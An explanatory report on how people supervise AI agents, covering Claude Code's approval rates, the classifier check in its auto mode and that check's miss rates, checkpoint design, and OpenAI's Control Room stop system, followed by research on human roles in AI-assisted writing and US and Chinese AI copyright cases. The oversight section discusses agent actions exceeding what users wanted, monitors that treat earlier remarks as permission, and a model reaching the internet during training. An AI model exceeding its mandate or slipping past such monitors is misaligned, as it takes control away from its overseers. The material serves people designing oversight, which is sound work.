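By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The high rate could reflect fatigue, but it alone doesn't prove that any users have stopped checking.

Anthropic also found, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the results, that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but the longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

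Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets these figures as a change in how experienced users supervise agents, with users intervening when something looks unusual instead of approving each step. They move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". If they know which moments matter, their oversight could be better targeted than a beginner's.

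There are less flattering explanations. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so interruptions may simply replace refusals. Turns without approval prompts may also contain more actions. If an experienced user's turn has twice as many actions as a beginner's, an interruption rate of 9% per turn is no higher per action than the beginner's 5%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also points out that some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, because manual approval is the default.

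Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety, according to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*. The conclusion is reasonable, although Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it run. The usage data can't show whether people who approve fewer actions individually also miss more harmful ones, because the data don't include a count of harmful actions that nobody stopped.

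In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks risky actions before they happen, in place of a person's approval. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the check. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over.

The check has two stages, and the second re-examines whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

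| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 85 per 1,000 harmless actions to 4, but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 harmful actions in the test, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers this a clear improvement for people who would otherwise check nothing, and arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. The software developer Simon Willison considers auto mode better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11% of the cases he was discussing.

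Requiring fewer human approvals reduces oversight if the agent then runs unchecked, but it can improve oversight if an automatic check covers the routine steps and the person spends the time saved reviewing actions that could do lasting damage.

### Where to put the checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a point at which the agent must wait for a person. Four kinds of action deserve one in most processes.

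| Pause before | Example | What the person should see |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible action | Deleting donor records | The full list, with some of the records open for comparison |
| Spending | Paying a mailing company | The amount, the recipient and the total spent so far |
| Outside communication | Emailing 5,000 donors | The final text, the recipients and any attachments |
| A change of plan | Using a database that was not in the original plan | Both plans and the reason for the change |

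An organisation could place them as follows.

1. List everything the agent's accounts and tools allow it to do, and remove whatever the task does not require. An agent that cannot make payments needs no checkpoint for them.
2. Make actions reversible where that is cheap. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers can review the edits and restore earlier versions. A charity that backs up its records could treat a deletion in the same way.
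3. Put a checkpoint before each remaining action of the kinds in the table. Limit total spending as well as single payments, since fifty payments of £20 come to £1,000.
4. Have a person approve a written plan at the start, and use separate software to compare the agent's actions with it. The agent may not report that it has changed the plan.
5. Group the steps between checkpoints into complete pieces of work, so that the reviewer sees related changes together. Mitchell and colleagues call this *batch review*.
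6. Build the display from the log, and put the agent's explanation underneath.
7. Plant errors to test the reviewer, and sample the steps between checkpoints. If harmful actions turn up there, move the checkpoints.

Each approval should also name the exact action it covers. Anthropic found that when its automatic check missed a harmful action, the check had usually detected the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission. People can make the same mistake. A fundraiser who agrees to "clean up the list" has not necessarily agreed to delete everyone who hasn't given money since 2019.

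### One hundred approvals or four

Suppose the charity's agent tidies the donor list and sends an appeal, and the fundraiser has an hour to supervise it. The agent could ask for approval 100 times, or only four times: for the plan, the deletions, the payment to the mailing company and the final email.

Each interruption also takes time, because the fundraiser has to remember what the agent was doing. The assumed time for this is 20 seconds for a small approval and three minutes for a substantial one.

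| | 100 small approvals | Four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 36 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Time spent getting back into the task | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Time left for checking | 16 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Harmful actions the fundraiser sees | 100% | 80% |
| Catch rate for those actions | 30% | 70% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 30% | 56% |

In 12 minutes the fundraiser can open twenty pairs of supposed duplicates and notice that a father and son with the same name have been merged into one donor record, but 16 seconds is barely enough time to read the request.

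The last three rows use invented rates, and the result depends on where the checkpoints are. If the checkpoints covered only 40% of the harmful actions, the fundraiser would stop 28% of them, slightly fewer than with 100 approvals. At these catch rates, four checkpoints stop more than 100 approvals do only if they cover more than about 43% of the harmful actions. If an automatic check also stopped 80% of the harmful actions that fall between the checkpoints, the total stopped would rise from 56% to 72%.

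The fundraiser must also use the time. Spending only 15 seconds on each of the four decisions loses the benefit, and anyone who checks the log will see how short the reviews were.

### The power to stop

Checkpoints cover only dangers that somebody foresaw, so a person also needs to be able to stop an agent between checkpoints. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks model jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job.

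According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), software checks whether a job still has permission to run each time it needs more output from the model, and rejects the request if somebody has marked the job as stopped. The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects every request until the service returns. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

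The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, and that decision can take much longer. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Pausing when in doubt is a good default, but in the slowest case the whole process would take 30 minutes and 35 seconds, and human review would take up 98% of that time. An alert may also not lead to a stop at all. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that this had happened at OpenAI.

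Bainbridge advised automating the response when a failure takes only seconds, and not building the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. OpenAI has moved in this direction. 凤凰网 reports that its monitors can now pause a job directly if the risk is high enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. People can then investigate while the job is stopped.

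Stopping an agent over a false alarm in research wastes some computing time, but elsewhere a sudden stop can itself do harm. If an agent is moving hospital appointments from one system to another, stopping it halfway could leave some patients with no appointment in either. The hospital should decide in advance whether the agent finishes moving the current patient's appointments or reverses the last change, and who can order a stop without asking a manager. Stopping an agent can't recall an email it has already sent, so outside communication needs a checkpoint.

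Once an agent is stopped, somebody has to take over. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person taking over from an agent similarly needs to catch up by reading its log, and needs enough skill to finish the job. Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that was impractical. The charity could practise both the handover and the manual work by stopping its agent halfway through a real task every few months and having the fundraiser read the log and finish the task by hand.

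## Choosing which part of a creative process to give to a person

Creative work usually has no right answer, so the catch rates that help decide where a person should supervise an agent can't help decide which part of writing a story to give to a person. Researchers instead look at how readers judge the quality of each work, how much the works differ from one another, and how the people involved feel about making them. The best role for a person depends on which of these matters most.

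### Better stories that are more alike

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. In the experiment, some writers of very short stories could get ideas from a language model. Readers found their stories more creative than those of writers without this help, but the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another.

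*Collective diversity* is how much works by many people differ from one another, regardless of their quality. Researchers call its loss *homogenisation*. It is easy to miss when reading one work at a time. An editor might like a story about a lighthouse keeper and a ghost, and notice the problem only after receiving thirty similar stories in a week.

*Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 studies by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, found the same pattern. People working with AI produced work that was modestly more creative than the work of people without it (an effect size of 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (an effect size of -0.86). The gain in creativity is consistent with the gain for creating content that Vaccaro and colleagues reported.

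### One person in a chain of AI writers

Most of these experiments gave a person an AI assistant. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse, where AI does most of the work and people do one part of it. Their experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 stories, counting each chain's draft and two revisions separately.

Each story went through a chain of six stages. One contributor planned it, another wrote a draft from the plan, and two rounds of review and revision followed. Each contributor received the writing prompt and the material from the previous stage. In some chains people did every stage, and in others the language model GPT-4 Turbo did. In the remaining chains people filled one role, as planner, writer, reviewer or reviser, and AI filled the others. There were 23 to 29 chains of each kind.

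Another 227 people then rated the stories for creativity on a seven-point scale, with four raters for each story. To measure diversity, Li and colleagues used software to turn each story into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A story's diversity score is one minus its average similarity to the other stories that the same kind of chain produced from the same prompt.

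| Who did the work | Diversity | Rated creativity |
|---|---|---|
| People at every stage | 0.53 | 4.35 |
| AI at every stage | 0.19 | 5.10 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 | Not significantly different from all-AI |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 | Not significantly different from all-AI |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 | 5.33 |
| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 | 4.54 |

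On these averages, human revisers recovered about 60% of the diversity lost when AI does everything, a human planner about half, a human writer about a quarter and human reviewers hardly any. Li and colleagues also report an effect size from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every story in one group scored higher than every story in the other. Chains with a human planner, writer or reviser scored higher on diversity than the all-AI chains, with effect sizes of 0.9 to 1. All four mixed arrangements still fell far short of the all-human chains, with effect sizes of 0.76 to 1 in favor of the all-human chains.

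The creativity results are much less certain. After Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the mixed arrangements differed significantly from the all-AI chains or from one another. The only significant difference was that stories with human reviewers scored higher than all-human stories (0.78). The revisers' average of 4.54 therefore suggests, but does not establish, that human revision lowers creativity.

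People enjoyed reviewing less than writing (effect size 0.52). Enjoyment otherwise varied little, and people in every role felt they had contributed about the same amount.

Li and colleagues then calculated which role is best for someone who values both creativity and diversity. Reviewing is best if diversity gets less than about 20% of the weight, planning if it gets between 20% and 50%, and revising if it gets more. Writing the draft is never best. These thresholds are less exact than they look, because they depend on creativity averages that were not reliably different in the experiment.

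### Why a human plan survives

Li and colleagues' explanation starts with what people and AI do when they work on a story. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the operations on story elements were paraphrases, and another 10% added detail. People more often removed an element (14%) or changed what it was or did (8%). Another AI model labelled the operations, so the percentages are approximate.

If AI mostly rewords and embellishes, it will keep the events in a human plan and add the polish that readers value. Stories from human plans lost only 0.04 of their diversity over the two rounds of AI revision. Stories that people drafted from an AI plan started at a similar level but lost 0.08, probably because the AI had already fixed the outline, so more of the human writer's contribution was in the wording, which later AI stages replaced.

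One prompt in the experiment led to stories about an AI becoming conscious. In two separate AI chains, a researcher treats the conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. In one human chain, scientists feared the awakening. Another human chain began with a young man asleep on a bench, which had little to do with the prompt. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first experience of having a body, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. An AI reviser might well have polished the original scene without reinterpreting it.

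Human revisers raised diversity by 0.23 between the draft and the final version because they made large changes and no AI stage followed to smooth them out. They were also free to remove things that readers liked, which would explain why the ratings moved towards the level of the all-human stories. Human reviewers could only give advice, and the AI revisers took up little of it, so the reviewers' role was close to nominal review.

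Planning also needed less human work. The planner contributed once to each story, whereas people revised it twice.

The size of the diversity gap is partly due to how Li and colleagues set up the AI. They used one older model, limited its randomness, and started its random choices from the same point each time. When they allowed more randomness or gave the AI different personas, its stories became more varied, but still less varied than the human ones.

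### What ordinary readers can judge

The raters and writers were members of the public, and the writers received $3.25 for a task of about 20 minutes. The ratings are good evidence of what ordinary readers think of short pieces by amateurs, which include a great deal of everyday writing, but poor evidence about writing for a literary magazine. Li and colleagues cite research in which experts gave more reliable ratings and stories by expert writers still scored above AI-generated ones. The finding that human revision may lower creativity therefore applies to amateurs working quickly, and a novelist might improve the same draft by revising it.

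Another limitation, which would also apply to expert raters, is that each rater read eight stories from eight different chains. Someone who read about the researcher and his daughter may never have seen the other version. Readers judge originality against the stories they already know, so a plot that AI produces repeatedly can keep earning high marks from new readers. A publisher therefore has to measure diversity separately.

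### How diversity changes as more people use AI

In practice, only some people use AI, and their share changes. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how this affects the whole collection of works. Let x be the share of people who use AI. H is the average difference between two works people made without AI, A is the average between two AI-assisted works, and D is the average between one work of each kind.

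Now pick two works at random. The chance that neither involved AI is (1 − x)², the chance that both did is x², and the chance of getting one of each is 2x(1 − x). Multiplying each average difference by its chance gives:

collective diversity = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)D

If H is 0.50, A is 0.20 and D is 0.45, collective diversity at half adoption is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.40.

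| Share of people using AI | Collective diversity | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | |
| 25% | 0.463 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 0.400 | 0.063 |
| 75% | 0.313 | 0.088 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.113 |

The last quarter of the population to adopt AI reduces diversity three times as much as the first quarter. When few people use AI, most comparisons involving an AI-assisted story are with human-only stories, and those differences are still large. As more people adopt it, most comparisons are with other AI-assisted stories, which are more alike. A magazine could see little change in diversity while a quarter of its contributors use AI and wrongly conclude that it has nothing to worry about.

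Collective diversity can also rise at first if AI-assisted works differ more from human works than human works differ from each other (D is larger than H). If D were 0.55 and A were 0.45, diversity would rise from 0.50 to about 0.52 when a third of people used AI, then fall to 0.45 when everybody did.

The formula only counts pairs, so the uncertainty is in the values. Nguyen and colleagues estimated them by assigning people to work with or without AI and then mixing the results in different proportions. Outside an experiment, people choose whether to use AI, and those who accept help may write differently from those who decline it. To check whether this mattered, the researchers let some participants choose. Between 50% and 67% accepted, depending on the kind of help. Diversity was 84%, 94% and 105% of the human-only level for the three kinds, close to the 83%, 91% and 104% estimated by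 mixing.

### Who finishes the work, and with how many models

Nguyen and colleagues used two short creative tasks. In one, participants proposed a one-sentence hypothesis, for example about why stars might be disappearing from the night sky. In the other, they wrote a story of three to five sentences around three given words. The researchers varied who supplied the ideas, who wrote the draft and who finished it.

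To explain the disappearing stars, people suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing them. Three answers from the AI all involved dark matter, or something like it, drifting across the galaxy. If everyone had copied the AI's answers, this would have produced the largest rise in average quality but also the largest drop in diversity.

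When AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the final text, full adoption made the hypotheses more diverse than those from people working alone, and the stories slightly less diverse. When people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text, diversity was lower in both tasks. In general, diversity was higher when a person produced the final version.

This seems to conflict with the case for human planning, which may be because the two experiments differ in who acted last. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's drafts went through two rounds of AI revision, while in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people wrote the final text from AI ideas. When people revised last in Li and colleagues' experiment, diversity was at least as high as with human planning. Li and colleagues also asked for more substantial plans, of at least 60 words, and suggested covering the conflict and the main characters,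 whereas the ideas in the other experiment were brief (the AI's were phrases of three to five words). A brief idea leaves nearly all the decisions to the AI, so if AI is going to finish the work, the person should probably plan it in detail.

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the single model with a mixture of five models, each writing as a randomly chosen persona, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington. The gains in diversity shrank as people did more of the work. Measured as a percentage of the human-only level, diversity rose by 44 to 46 points when people only copied the AI's answers, and by 13 to 18 points when AI finished work from a person's ideas or draft. When people wrote the text from AI ideas, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8.

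A separate test with human judges supports these calculations. Three people sorted batches of 20 hypotheses, grouping those that expressed much the same idea, without knowing where the hypotheses came from.

| Who produced the 20 hypotheses | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
| One model alone | 1.8 |
| A mixture of models and personas | 7.2 |
| People using one model's ideas | 7.7 |
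| People using the mixture's ideas | 8.5 |

This test had only two tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the gap between 1.8 and 7.2 is striking, because no person took part in writing either set.

### Whether the process needs a person at all

If AI can produce good and varied work by itself, a human role needs another justification. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) seriously challenges the idea that people are needed for quality. The study compared pairs of AI agents with pairs of people on three problems: improving the food in a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive staff parties and getting society to save water. Trained judges rated 1,212 solutions, including some from an AI working alone.

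In one kind of AI pair, one agent proposed a solution and the other criticised it and marked it out of ten. They continued until the mark was ten, which took about four exchanges. In the other kind, both agents proposed and criticised. Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. Their advantage on usefulness was less consistent, and in one task their solutions were no more useful than those of the human pairs.

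The comparison favoured the AI in some respects. The AI pairs had to keep revising until they reached full marks, while the people could organise their work as they liked and stop when they were satisfied. Groups of people are also known to lose good ideas through politeness and uneven effort. The experiment did not test individuals working alone or people working with AI, and it did not measure how similar the solutions were to one another. But the AI was GPT-4, an old model now, so a current one would probably do better. For short answers to problems like these, it would be hard to justify a human role by the quality of each answer.

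Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, challenge the argument from variety. They compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 that MBA students had produced in 2021 for products that would sell to college students for $50 or less. College-age people said which products they would buy, and GPT-4 had produced 35 of the 40 most attractive ideas. Rewriting the students' ideas in the AI's style made no significant difference, so more persuasive wording does not explain the result.

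The students' ideas were more varied and slightly more novel. The researchers then tried several ways to make the AI's ideas more varied, mainly using GPT-4o, a later model.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
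| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o told to make existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |

Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, worked at least as well as human guidance. Telling the AI to be bolder backfired because many of the resulting ideas involved scents.

The "human guidance" in this test consisted only of the students' old ideas, though. No student worked with the AI as it looked for different solutions to the same problems. Someone who saw the results and redirected the search might have done better. The comparison also ranks these methods by diversity alone, but a company also needs products that people want to buy.

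An average can also hide repetition. When the researchers tried stranger personas, including Martians, the AI's ideas moved further from the students' but still formed clusters. The average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, but some students' ideas remained far from anything the AI suggested. Ideas far from the AI's tended to attract fewer buyers, so a company would lose little by missing most of them. However, students and AI produced the same number of ideas that were above the median in both novelty and appeal.

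A publisher or company that wants variety should therefore try several models and personas before it pays for human planners. A single model is an unreliable alternative because newer models are not always more varied. One of the newer models tested, o3-mini, kept suggesting desk organisers. The case for adding people is strongest for longer work, where AI with personas was still less diverse than people in the chain experiment, and where a person can build on the mixture's ideas.

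### Keeping the person in the lead

How an AI system takes part can also affect variety and how much a person feels the result is theirs. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to find new uses for parts of a car. In one version of the task, the AI took a person's idea of up to ten words and rewrote it in a single step. In another, it offered analogies and information, then asked questions, while the person developed the idea. One participant started with the idea of using a car's cameras for video calls, then turned it into a personal security system after the AI mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared.

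Four innovation staff from a car manufacturer rated the quality of the ideas, and participants reported their sense of ownership and mental workload.

| What the AI did | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the person worked alone | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Answered as an ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
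| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

An AI that rewrote people's ideas raised their quality by 0.43 points over working alone (effect size 0.55), and one that asked questions raised it by 0.28 points (effect size 0.36). Questions led to more diversity than rewriting (effect size 0.76) and a stronger sense of ownership (0.57), but required more effort. In a sample of 20 conversations with the AI that rewrote ideas, 90% of people accepted its version without developing it further.

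Whether the questions increased diversity depends on the comparison. In the first experiment, they led to more diversity than one-step rewriting but no more than an ordinary chatbot. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students. The questions again led to more diversity than one-step rewriting (an effect size of 0.39), but not significantly more than an AI that led the process in several steps and let the person choose among suggestions. They led to less diversity than the ordinary chatbot. The result for ownership is stronger, with the questions scoring higher than both kinds of AI-led process and the chatbot.

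Rewards also influence how people use the same tool. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 400 people write a short sales pitch for a digital camera, half of them with AI. Some could win a bonus for being among the most original, and others could earn one for meeting a standard of technical quality. Among those with AI, the originality bonus led to more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures. People who could win it still used the AI but copied less of its wording, which typically made up 67% of their pitches, compared with 87% among those rewarded for technical quality.

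Greater originality came with a modest drop in technical quality, as scored by a language model, and the pitches were still less varied than those that people wrote alone. Of the two bonuses, only the one for originality was a competition for a limited number of prizes, so a prize for the clearest pitch might have changed people's behaviour too.

In a smaller experiment with 200 people writing short stories, the originality bonus had an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Everyone had up to five minutes to outline a story before anyone could use AI, yet the AI-assisted stories were still more alike than those written without it. Planning first does not fully prevent this similarity if the writer then asks AI for a complete draft, as 91% of those with AI did at least once. Many of these drafts began in similar ways, often with the narrator waking up somewhere.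 The participants' own changes made the final stories much more varied than the first AI drafts.

People who had used AI more for writing tended to keep more of its text, and their work was less varied as a result. This is only a correlation, and these people may have had other aims, but an organisation should not assume that its most experienced AI users will produce its most distinctive work.

### Choosing the role by the aim

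To improve the quality of each piece, it makes sense to use people earlier and give AI the last pass. Nguyen and colleagues found higher average quality when AI finished a person's draft than when a person finished the AI's draft. Publishers working with skilled professionals should also test the opposite order, because these experiments mostly involved amateurs. None of the experiments tested a person whose only job was to choose one piece from many finished ones, which is what many editors do.

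For variety, a person should either write a detailed plan before seeing the AI's ideas or produce the final version. A publisher that wants both quality and variety can first try having a person write the plan, since this preserved much of the variety without a clear loss of quality. Using several models and rewarding originality can help with either arrangement.

If the goal is the maker's own satisfaction, the maker should do the writing, even if someone else would rate the result slightly lower. Participants felt the strongest ownership when they wrote without AI. Someone who wants help can use an AI that asks questions and leaves the decisions to them. Legal authorship depends on other tests than a sense of ownership.

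Suppose a publisher wants 40 stories for an anthology and can pay for one hour of a writer's time on each. The writers could spend that hour planning a story for AI to write and revise, or rewriting an AI draft. The publisher could try each method on 20 stories, using the same prompts for both. Readers would rate each story without knowing how it was made, and the writers would say which job they would take again. Someone else could then group the stories in each set that have much the same plot and count the groups. If the planned stories form 12 groups and the rewritten ones form 15, but readers clearly prefer the planned stories, the publisher has to decide whether three more plots are worth the lower ratings. If either set forms only four groups, the publisher should change the prompts or the models before ordering more stories.

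## Showing that a person is the author

The publisher of the 40-story anthology would probably want to stop others from copying it. Copyright gives this power to authors, so the publisher needs to know which parts of each story a person wrote. In American law, the author is generally the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression, such as specific sentences or a drawing, and copyright covers that expression but not the idea.

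A person may therefore contribute most creatively by planning a story, but that role may also give them the weakest claim to copyright. A human plan preserves much of a story's variety, but if AI writes the prose, copyright may cover little beyond the wording of the plan. A writer who revises an AI draft adds new sentences, which copyright can cover.

### An AI as the only author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In 2018 he applied to register it with the U.S. Copyright Office, naming the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Office refused. Thaler lost in a district court in 2023 and then in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 2025 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). On 2 March 2026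 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without comment.

The D.C. Circuit relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. These provisions make no sense if the author is a machine. The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* left open how much human involvement is enough to make someone an author, because, as Thaler told the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), he neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. The D.C. Circuit did make clear that a person who uses AI can still be an author. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case neither approved nor rejected the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, an article from the law firm Munck Wilson, looks to *Allen v. Perlmutter* for an answer on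 works that people make by prompting.

### 624 prompts and a prize

Jason Allen wanted a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera. He made it with Midjourney, which generates images from written prompts, and called it *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. It won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022.

Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, describes his process. Each prompt produced four images. He studied them, reworded the prompt and tried again, 624 times in all. He estimates that this took 114.4 hours, allowing one minute to generate each set of images and about ten to review it. He then fixed flaws and added elements in Photoshop, and sharpened the picture with Gigapixel AI.

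Allen's application to the Copyright Office did not mention AI. The Office learned from news coverage that he had used it, and asked for his prompts, the image Midjourney had generated and a description of his edits. He described the kinds of prompt he had used but kept the wording secret, comparing it to a magic trick that seems less impressive once explained. The examiner accepted that he had added some creative work and offered to consider registering that work if he disclaimed the rest. He refused. The Office issued its final refusal in September 2023, and he sued a year later.

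Allen could have disclaimed the generated image in a brief statement, but he would have given up most of what he wanted to protect. The figures, poses, composition and lighting in the finished picture are nearly identical to those in Midjourney's version. Allen complains that somebody is selling unauthorised reproductions online. With a disclaimer, he could have objected to the copying of his Photoshop work but not of the singers and the stage.

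His main argument compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a machine had recorded the image. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) agrees that a person can be an author while using a machine, but points out that the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. In a later case, a court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the subjects' pose or clothing, or the church behind them.

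The Office thinks a better comparison is a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts. It cites another Midjourney prompt, which asked for a happy white bunny with low ears. In the four resulting pictures, several bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. The angle, pose and lighting also varied. The Office argues that if one prompt can lead to such different pictures, its writer did not determine how any of them expressed the idea.

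Allen was in the loop throughout, since no image went forward without his approval, but the Office does not regard approval as authorship. He compares himself to a film director instructing a camera operator, and says that any director who needed 624 takes would replace the operator. The repeated attempts show how hard he worked, but American copyright law does not reward effort alone. They also support the Office's case, because someone whose instructions keep failing has limited control.

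Allen also argues that artists can adopt accidents as their own. A court suggested in 1951 that an engraver startled by thunder could claim the resulting variation in a print. The Copyright Office replies that the engraver's slip is still the engraver's own work, whereas Midjourney generated Allen's whole image.

The Colorado court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as undecided on 7 July, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists William J. Martinez as the judge. A ruling might not settle the wider question. The Office wants the judge to ask whether its refusal was reasonable, and argues that if Allen wins, the court should only send the application back for reconsideration. It also says the case does not concern newer models, released since early 2025, that let people edit an image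 step by step in plain English.

### What the Copyright Office accepts

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) distinguishes between several kinds of human contribution.

| What the person does | What copyright can cover |
|---|---|
| Writes prompts | Perhaps the prompts themselves, but not the output, given how current tools work |
| Gives the AI their own drawing, photograph or text | Whatever remains perceptible of it in the output |
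| Selects and arranges generated material | The creative selection and arrangement, but not each generated piece |
| Modifies generated material | The creative changes |
| Uses AI for brainstorming or as an assisting tool | The person's work, as usual |

The US Copyright Office tested prompting by using a prompt to generate a picture of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, size, pose and expression. The picture also contained a human hand that did not belong there.

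Some respondents to the Office's consultation disagreed with this reasoning. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. The Authors Guild doubted that people could show enough control over an unpredictable process. The Office agreed with the Guild, but only about current technology. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works* (2025) predicts that the Office will register more such works as tools give people more options.

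Supplying one's own material is a safer way to show authorship than prompting, but it does not always work. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report* (2025) describes an applicant named Sahni, who took a photograph and used AI to apply the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* to it. The Copyright Office refused to register the image in 2023 because it could not separate his contribution from the AI's. Skadden considers that decision consistent with the Office's 2025 report, but the two are hard to reconcile if the photograph's composition is still visible under the brushstrokes. Someone in Sahni's position should keep the original photograph and claim only what remains of it in the final image.

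Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and used Midjourney to generate the pictures. When the US Copyright Office learned how the pictures were made, it replaced the original registration with one that covers the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

AI generated all the visual material in "A Single Piece of American Cheese", which was registered in January 2025. Kent Keirsey, who runs the software company Invoke, began with a generated image and used a technique called inpainting to replace chosen areas of it about 35 times. The Copyright Office first refused to register the work, then accepted it after the company explained the process. The registration covers how Keirsey selected, coordinated and arranged the generated pieces.

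By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI.

### How Chinese courts have treated prompting

In November 2023, in *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court recognised Li as the author of a picture of a young woman made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had not drawn any of the picture, but had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters, and changed both after seeing early results. The court held that these choices reflected Li's own intellectual work. It awarded Li 500 yuan, about $70, because a blogger, Liu, had used the picture without permission.

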